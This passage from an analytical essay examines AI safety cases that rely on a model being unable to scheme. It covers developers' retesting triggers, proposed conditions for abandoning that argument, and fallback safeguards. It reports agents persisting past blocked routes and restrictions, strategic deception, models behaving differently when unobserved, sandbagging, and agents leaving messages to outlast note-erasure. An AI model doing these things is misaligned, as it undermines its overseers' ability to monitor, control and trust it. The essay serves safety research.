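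Google also changed how it used the results. Phuong and colleagues had presented them as evidence that could support a safety case. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google called this approach to misalignment exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, but it still gave the results considerable weight. Outside testers had found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. Google could not make the same argument about a later model that was as prone to deception but scored better on the stealth and situational awareness tests.

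The report did address one weakness in the earlier tests, their lack of measures against deliberate underperformance. Google's staff read transcripts and found clear cases of Gemini 3 Pro recognising that it was in an artificial environment, but no cases of it underperforming on purpose. They had run the tests on a similar earlier version, so the result also depended on Google's judgement that the final version was not materially more capable.

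In April 2026, Google DeepMind made stealth and situational awareness a tracked capability level in its Frontier Safety Framework. When a model reaches that level, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk and may consider the model's inclinations and the defences around it as well as its abilities. A model can therefore still be acceptable for other reasons when the inability argument no longer holds.

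The framework also contains something close to a validity window. For its more serious "critical" levels, it sets alert thresholds slightly lower, in case a model reaches the level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind may move these thresholds or run its early warning tests more often if progress is too fast for the margin. But the framework describes alert thresholds only for critical levels, and the level for stealth and situational awareness is a "tracked" one.

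Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter on loss of control. The chapter assesses the model against both kinds of capability level, makes a broader assessment of loss-of-control risk with its own key assumptions, and examines alignment separately, including cheating and overreach. The comparison of pass counts stops at Gemini 3 Pro, before the large jump in general ability that came with Argon, so developers cannot use it to calculate a rate of change for the period in which they would most want one.

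### Whether the argument has already expired

The strongest reason to think the argument no longer holds for leading agents is how they behave when blocked. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour looking for a way past restrictions that had made earlier models give up. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), reports that Argon agents told never to give up on an impossible task kept finding new routes after researchers blocked the old ones. By 2024, Balesni and colleagues already thought that leading models were close to having the reasoning needed for scheming, though only in a form that people could easily oversee with dedicated effort.

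These agents were pursuing assigned goals, which is a good reason to doubt that they are schemers but a much weaker reason to think they cannot scheme. A model that can persist for an hour at an assigned goal has the ability that the safety argument depends on it lacking. A developer would need separate evidence that the model could not apply this ability to a goal of its own.

The inability may still hold for now, because carrying out a complicated plan takes more than persistence. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with several steps. Google's experts agreed that it could not reliably do this from start to finish without help. METR's reviewers also judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But the Gemini result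 is about a year old and predates Argon, and both judgements support a claim only about particular models at particular dates, without a rate that could extend it to their successors.

A more sceptical position is that such tests never established inability, so there was no valid argument to expire. Researchers disagree about how strongly to state the results. Phuong and colleagues write that a model that fails their tests is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, while DeepMind's web page for *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* says only that such a model "very likely isn't capable" of scheming successfully. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that its model had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, but added that it lacked high confidence that its tests had brought those capabilities out.

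This criticism is stronger for goal-directedness because persistence is easy to change. It would go too far if it required certainty, which no safety case provides. Testers could still support a limited inability claim if the model gave up well before it could do harm in the intended use, even after a serious effort to make it persist. For a small model that gets no further training on long tasks, such a result might hold for months. For a leading agent still being trained on long tasks, existing evidence does not justify relying on the result for any length of time.

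## When to test again, and which results should end reliance on the argument

A developer that still relies on a low score needs a rule for when to repeat the test. Large AI companies already have such rules for dangerous abilities in general, as part of their voluntary safety policies. METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one. The policies deal with weapons, hacking and automated research more than with persistence, but an argument from low goal-directedness would have to fit within them.

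### What the current rules require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. If it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The policy does not set an amount of compute that triggers a new test.

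Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, required a comprehensive assessment once a model was four times ahead of the last fully tested model in effective compute. This measure converts a gain in performance into the extra training compute that would have produced it. The policy also required an assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect, and reinforcement learning fell mainly under this rule. The company dropped both triggers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now asks for a strong overall argument for safety because, it says, nobody can yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

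Google DeepMind has made a similar change. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models every time effective compute grew sixfold, which it estimated meant a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The testing process in its April 2026 framework includes neither the sixfold nor the three-month interval.

Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. At the end of a post-training run, it checks various checkpoints for a material change in capability, using indicators such as model size and general benchmark results. It repeats the full assessment only if performance has materially improved and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The second condition suits an argument from low goal-directedness, because a fairly small rise in goal-directedness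 could undermine it. But if the model becomes more persistent without improving on general benchmarks, staff may never consider whether the argument still holds. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, also criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

OpenAI (2026) still calls its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) the foundation of its approach. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not covered by existing safeguards. Examples include every frontier model released outside the company, and agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only staff use them. It also covers changes in how people can use an existing model, such as significant new features, if they mean the earlier report no longer reasonably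 applies. It doesn't set a compute multiple or fixed interval for testing.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under the EU rules, OpenAI has committed to reconsider at least every six months whether to update its safety reports on its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities or if a new integration makes the model riskier. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the Code, sets trigger points for light and full evaluations.

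None of the three companies' policies appears to count reinforcement learning separately. Google DeepMind's policy and the EU commitments refer to post-training, which also includes imitation and safety training.

Anthropic's policy comes closest to naming goal-directedness. It recommends that developers make a strong case against sabotage once AI systems have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". It doesn't define "moderate". OpenAI has a research category for long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause severe harm. It has not set a level of this ability that would by itself require safeguards.

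### How a compute trigger can miss a threefold rise

A retesting trigger based on total training compute is convenient because developers already record the total, but it can miss a large increase in reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning made up 10% of all compute at the last test and has since tripled while pre-training stayed the same, the total has risen by only 20%, from 100 units to 120. A developer that retests when the total quadruples would not be close to testing again.

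| Reinforcement learning's share at the last test | Rise in total compute if it triples | How much it can grow before the total quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 61-fold |
| 10% | 20% | 31-fold |
| 30% | 60% | 11-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 7-fold |

Kourabi and Patel's estimate for Qwen is close to the top row.

Anthropic's old trigger for retesting, a fourfold increase in effective compute, was better than this because effective compute depends on performance. Even a little reinforcement learning would count as a fourfold increase if it raised scores enough. But the developer chooses the tests, and scores on short automated tests might barely change when a model stops giving up.

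Counting only the reinforcement learning since the last test would take almost no effort and would catch the threefold rise. But it would miss imitation training, which was enough to make Zou and colleagues' model persist. It could also miss a small amount of training of a new kind. If a 50% increase triggered a new test, 20 extra steps after a 2,000-step run would not trigger one, because they add only 1%. Yet 20 steps were enough to create a large gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour in the version of Kimi K2.6 with implanted traits.

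### Other triggers

A developer should therefore also track the tasks it trains the model on. Task length is probably the most relevant fact for persistence, but the average can hide changes in it. If attempts average 50 steps and the developer replaces 2% of them with attempts of 1,000 steps, the average rises only to 69. It would be better to retest whenever training regularly includes tasks, say, twice as long as any the model had practised before the last test. A more skilled model also needs fewer steps for the same work, so the step count can fall while tasks become harder.

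New kinds of environment are a reason to test again because a model may learn a general habit of persisting from many different short tasks, even if task length and compute stay the same. It can be hard to decide which environments count as new. A second spreadsheet program probably doesn't, while a first task in which other agents interfere probably does. A developer that adds environments every week cannot run a full assessment each time, so it needs a quick screening test. For example, testers could stage a setback in 50 runs and count how often the model carries on. If the rate has risen from 30% to 50% since an earlier set of 50 runs, the difference is about twice its standard error. That is enough to justify a full assessment, but not to conclude that the model has become more persistent.

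A model can also become more persistent without further training, as Cai and colleagues' agents did when given a better controller. Retesting after every change in software or permissions would catch such cases but would be expensive, because product teams may change prompts and tools daily and customers build software that the developer never sees. Testing with the best available controller from the start reduces this expense, since only a better controller or wider permissions would then require a new test. OpenAI already treats the abilities brought out by any single attempt as a lower bound on what could emerge in real use.

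Elapsed time is the easiest trigger for an outsider to check, and it works even if nobody notices that anything has changed. For leading models it is slow. Anthropic's reports may describe its models as they were 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later, so an assessment can be about seven months old before its replacement appears. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the length of task that a leading model can finish almost quadruples in that time. (Anthropic's rule for more capable models should require an earlier analysis in many such cases.)

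Shorter intervals have a drawback too, because they can lead to rushed tests. Anthropic (2026) reports that under its first policy, which set a three-month interval, it finished one round of tests three days late. The company used the delay to get better performance out of the model, and later extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. Rushing is a particular problem for an inability argument, because testers who run out of time are more likely to miss what the model can do.

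Incidents can reveal persistence that no one thought to test for, as happened with the long-running model that OpenAI paused. But by then the model has already acted, and nobody can respond to an incident they don't detect.

A reasonable policy would combine several of these triggers, though total compute would add little. During training, the developer would run the screening test after a set amount of reinforcement learning and whenever tasks became much longer or different in kind. After release, the developer would repeat the test whenever the model was given better software or wider permissions. The developer would run a full assessment if the screening result changed, an incident occurred or six months had passed since the last full assessment.

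### Testing before training has finished

If a developer tests only before release, its own staff may already have used the model for months. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have rules that partly address this. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, it will choose a checkpoint to assess during development. Google DeepMind checks models at the end of a post-training run, and its misalignment rules require it to judge the remaining risk acceptable before outside release or high-risk internal use, but not before further development. Anthropic reviews models before deploying them internally and also monitors them during training.

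How often to test depends on how quickly training makes the model more likely to persist after a setback. If the odds of persisting double every 100 steps from a starting rate of 5%, tests every 200 steps would give readings of 5%, 17% and 46%. The middle reading gives the developer a chance to act. Tests every 400 steps would go straight from 5% to 46%. A developer that doesn't know the rate of increase should test more often at first, and again after any change in the training tasks.

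Saving more checkpoints than anyone plans to test also helps. If the last of 64 saved checkpoints is too persistent, a developer can test one from the middle, discard the half in which nothing changed, and repeat. About six tests would locate the change if the trait rose once and stayed high. In some of the Kimi K2.6 runs, the gap in behaviour appeared early and then shrank, so this search could miss it.

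More testing also gives developers more results to choose from. If ten checkpoints all have a true goal-directedness score of 0.60, and each measurement has a typical error of 0.05, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 0.52. A developer that released that checkpoint and quoted its score would understate its goal-directedness by about 0.08 on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new tasks, and using only the second result, avoids this error.

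Monitoring training provides evidence with less effort than running tests, because the model meets many setbacks during training anyway. It can't replace tests, though, because a training task might never give the model a chance to persist after the task ends.

### Proposed conditions for giving up the argument

None of these policies specifies which results should end reliance on low goal-directedness. The following conditions are proposals, not existing rules. A developer should stop using the argument if any one of them holds:

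- The upper bound of the score reaches the threshold set for the intended use.
- The test reaches its ceiling, because the model scores near the maximum or is still working when time runs out.
- A modest change to the prompt or tools makes the model persist.
- The model reliably behaves differently when it believes that no one is watching.
- An incident shows persistence that the tests missed.

The condition on the upper bound puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the threshold is 0.80 and the score is 0.70 with a margin of error of 0.12, the upper bound is 0.82, so the developer can no longer rule out that the model is too persistent, even though it has not shown that it is. As a precedent, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to act as though a model had passed a dangerous level if it could not show that the model was far enough below it.

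If a model keeps working until a test's time limit, the test gives no upper bound on how long it would persist. Zou and colleagues' trained model used all 12 hours on each problem, and it might have stopped after 13 hours or 130. A few such runs might be enough to void the argument even if the average run is short, because a scheme needs only one long run. Developers could lengthen the test, which might restore the argument, but they shouldn't rely on it until the longer test is done.

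The condition about prompts and tools needs a limit, because with months of work somebody could probably build a controller that keeps almost any model on task, and the argument would then be void for nearly every model. "Modest" should mean what an ordinary user or employee could do within a few days in the intended deployment, without retraining the model. What an outsider could build matters less if a company runs the model only in its own fixed software, but a company that sells access to programmers has to assume that some of them will build a better controller.

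If a model tries harder when it believes nobody is watching, that is a reason to give up the argument, because tests run under observation don't describe the behaviour that matters. The difference doesn't have to be proof of scheming, and it isn't. The best test therefore compares persistence directly, such as how often the model continues after a setback with and without apparent monitoring. With 100 runs of each kind, a gap of five percentage points could easily be chance, while 20 points would be hard to explain that way. OpenAI's framework has a similar rule for models that underperform on purpose, which requires testers to find a method that overcomes the underperformance or use a cautious upper bound.

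One incident can void a claim that a model *cannot* persist, but not necessarily a claim that it *rarely* does. If none of 100 test runs showed long persistence, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, so a single case among 100,000 real sessions would not contradict the test. The developer would have to check whether such cases were more common than it had assumed, and whether even the assumed rate was acceptable.

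These conditions are strict, and probably few leading agents would pass all of them today. A developer that gives up the argument loses only one reason for calling its model safe. It may have others, and it has not conceded that the model is dangerous. This is a reply to defenders of the argument, who could object that the conditions make it useless just when developers need it.

### False alarms, and whether the argument can recover

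Repeated testing makes false alarms likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, a developer that tests 20 checkpoints has a 64% chance of at least one. Requiring a second test on fresh tasks to confirm each alarm would cut this to about 5%, but it would also miss more real changes. A test that detects a real change 80% of the time would detect it twice in a row only 64% of the time. A developer can reduce this problem by suspending reliance on the argument after the first alarm and restoring it only if the second test, with more runs, puts the upper bound below the threshold.

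The disruption a false alarm causes depends on what else supports the safety case. If monitoring and restricted access already limit the harm a model could do, suspending one argument for a week means a few days of testing. If low goal-directedness is the main support, the same alarm could halt a product, and staff would be under pressure to explain it away.

Under Google DeepMind's framework, when a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that its capabilities remain far from the critical level, the response may include moving the threshold. That is sensible if the threshold was mistakenly set too low, but if a developer moves it after every alarm, it no longer works as a warning. Writing down beforehand what would justify moving it would help, as would asking an outside reviewer to agree.

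A later low score can restore the argument if the alarm came from a fault in the test, such as mistaking a loop for persistence. Returning to an earlier checkpoint can also restore it, because the old result came from testing that same model. The developer would still have to check that nobody has since found a better controller for that model.

Restoring the argument by further training is harder. Training can reduce a trait, as it reduced Olmo 3's mentions of being in a test, but it might also teach a model to show less of the trait when tested. A low score is then weaker evidence than it would be for a model that had never shown the trait in testing. Suppose a developer retrains a persistent model and thinks there is a 70% chance that this worked. A model that is no longer persistent gets a low score 90% of the time, and one that still is gets a low score 30% of the time, either by chance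 or because it hides the trait. After a low score, there is still a 12.5% chance that the model is persistent. If the developer had been 95% confident before the test that the model was not persistent, the remaining chance would be under 2%.

Retraining may also leave the model's ability to persist intact and easy to bring back. Before relying on the argument again, a developer should try to restore that persistence with a small amount of training, a good controller, and tasks unlike those used in the retraining. If none of these works, the low score is much more convincing.

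### What would have to support the safety case instead

Once the argument fails, a developer should put the probability that the model can scheme at or near 100%. In the illustrative estimate based on Balesni and colleagues' formula, this change raised the risk tenfold. To offset it, the developer would have to cut one of the other two factors to a tenth, for example by reducing the chance that scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome from 5% to 0.5%.

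According to Anthropic's policy, the argument that models will not commit sabotage may at first be fairly simple and rely heavily on what models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument will probably need some combination of restrictions, code review, monitoring, tests showing that models cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage.

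Anthropic has already made such a change for a different threshold, the ability to automate the work of a junior researcher. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but found that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company wanted. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage without waiting for evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. A developer whose safety case depends on low goal-directedness could do the same while its model still passes its tests.

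The remaining support for the model's safety also depends on why the argument failed. If the model was still pursuing its goal when the test ended, evidence that it is well aligned may be as good as before. If it behaved differently when unobserved, most of that evidence is suspect, because it comes largely from tests in which the model may have known people were watching. The developer would then have to rely mainly on limits on what the model could do. In either case, the developer needs to repeat tests of harmful abilities such as hacking, because a model that used to give up may have scored below its real ability.

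Restricted deployment is the closest substitute for low persistence. One claim that OpenAI accepts in a case against misalignment is that a system's design and permissions prevent the model from persisting long enough to do harm. A developer could end every session after an hour, erase the model's notes and require a person to approve any action outside a closed environment. An outsider can check these limits more easily than a tendency inside the model, and further training does not remove them. A more capable model might still do more harm within the hour, or find a way around the limits. The UK evaluation also showed that erasing an agent's own notes is not enough if the agent can leave messages where later agents will find them.

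These limits would make the model much less useful for the long tasks its developer trained it to do, so the developer will be under pressure to relax them. Before it does, it needs to have monitoring or strong evidence of alignment ready. OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. A developer that waits until the argument from low goal-directedness has failed may have nothing else to rely on, and would have to suspend access or go back to an earlier model while it prepares the monitoring or evidence.
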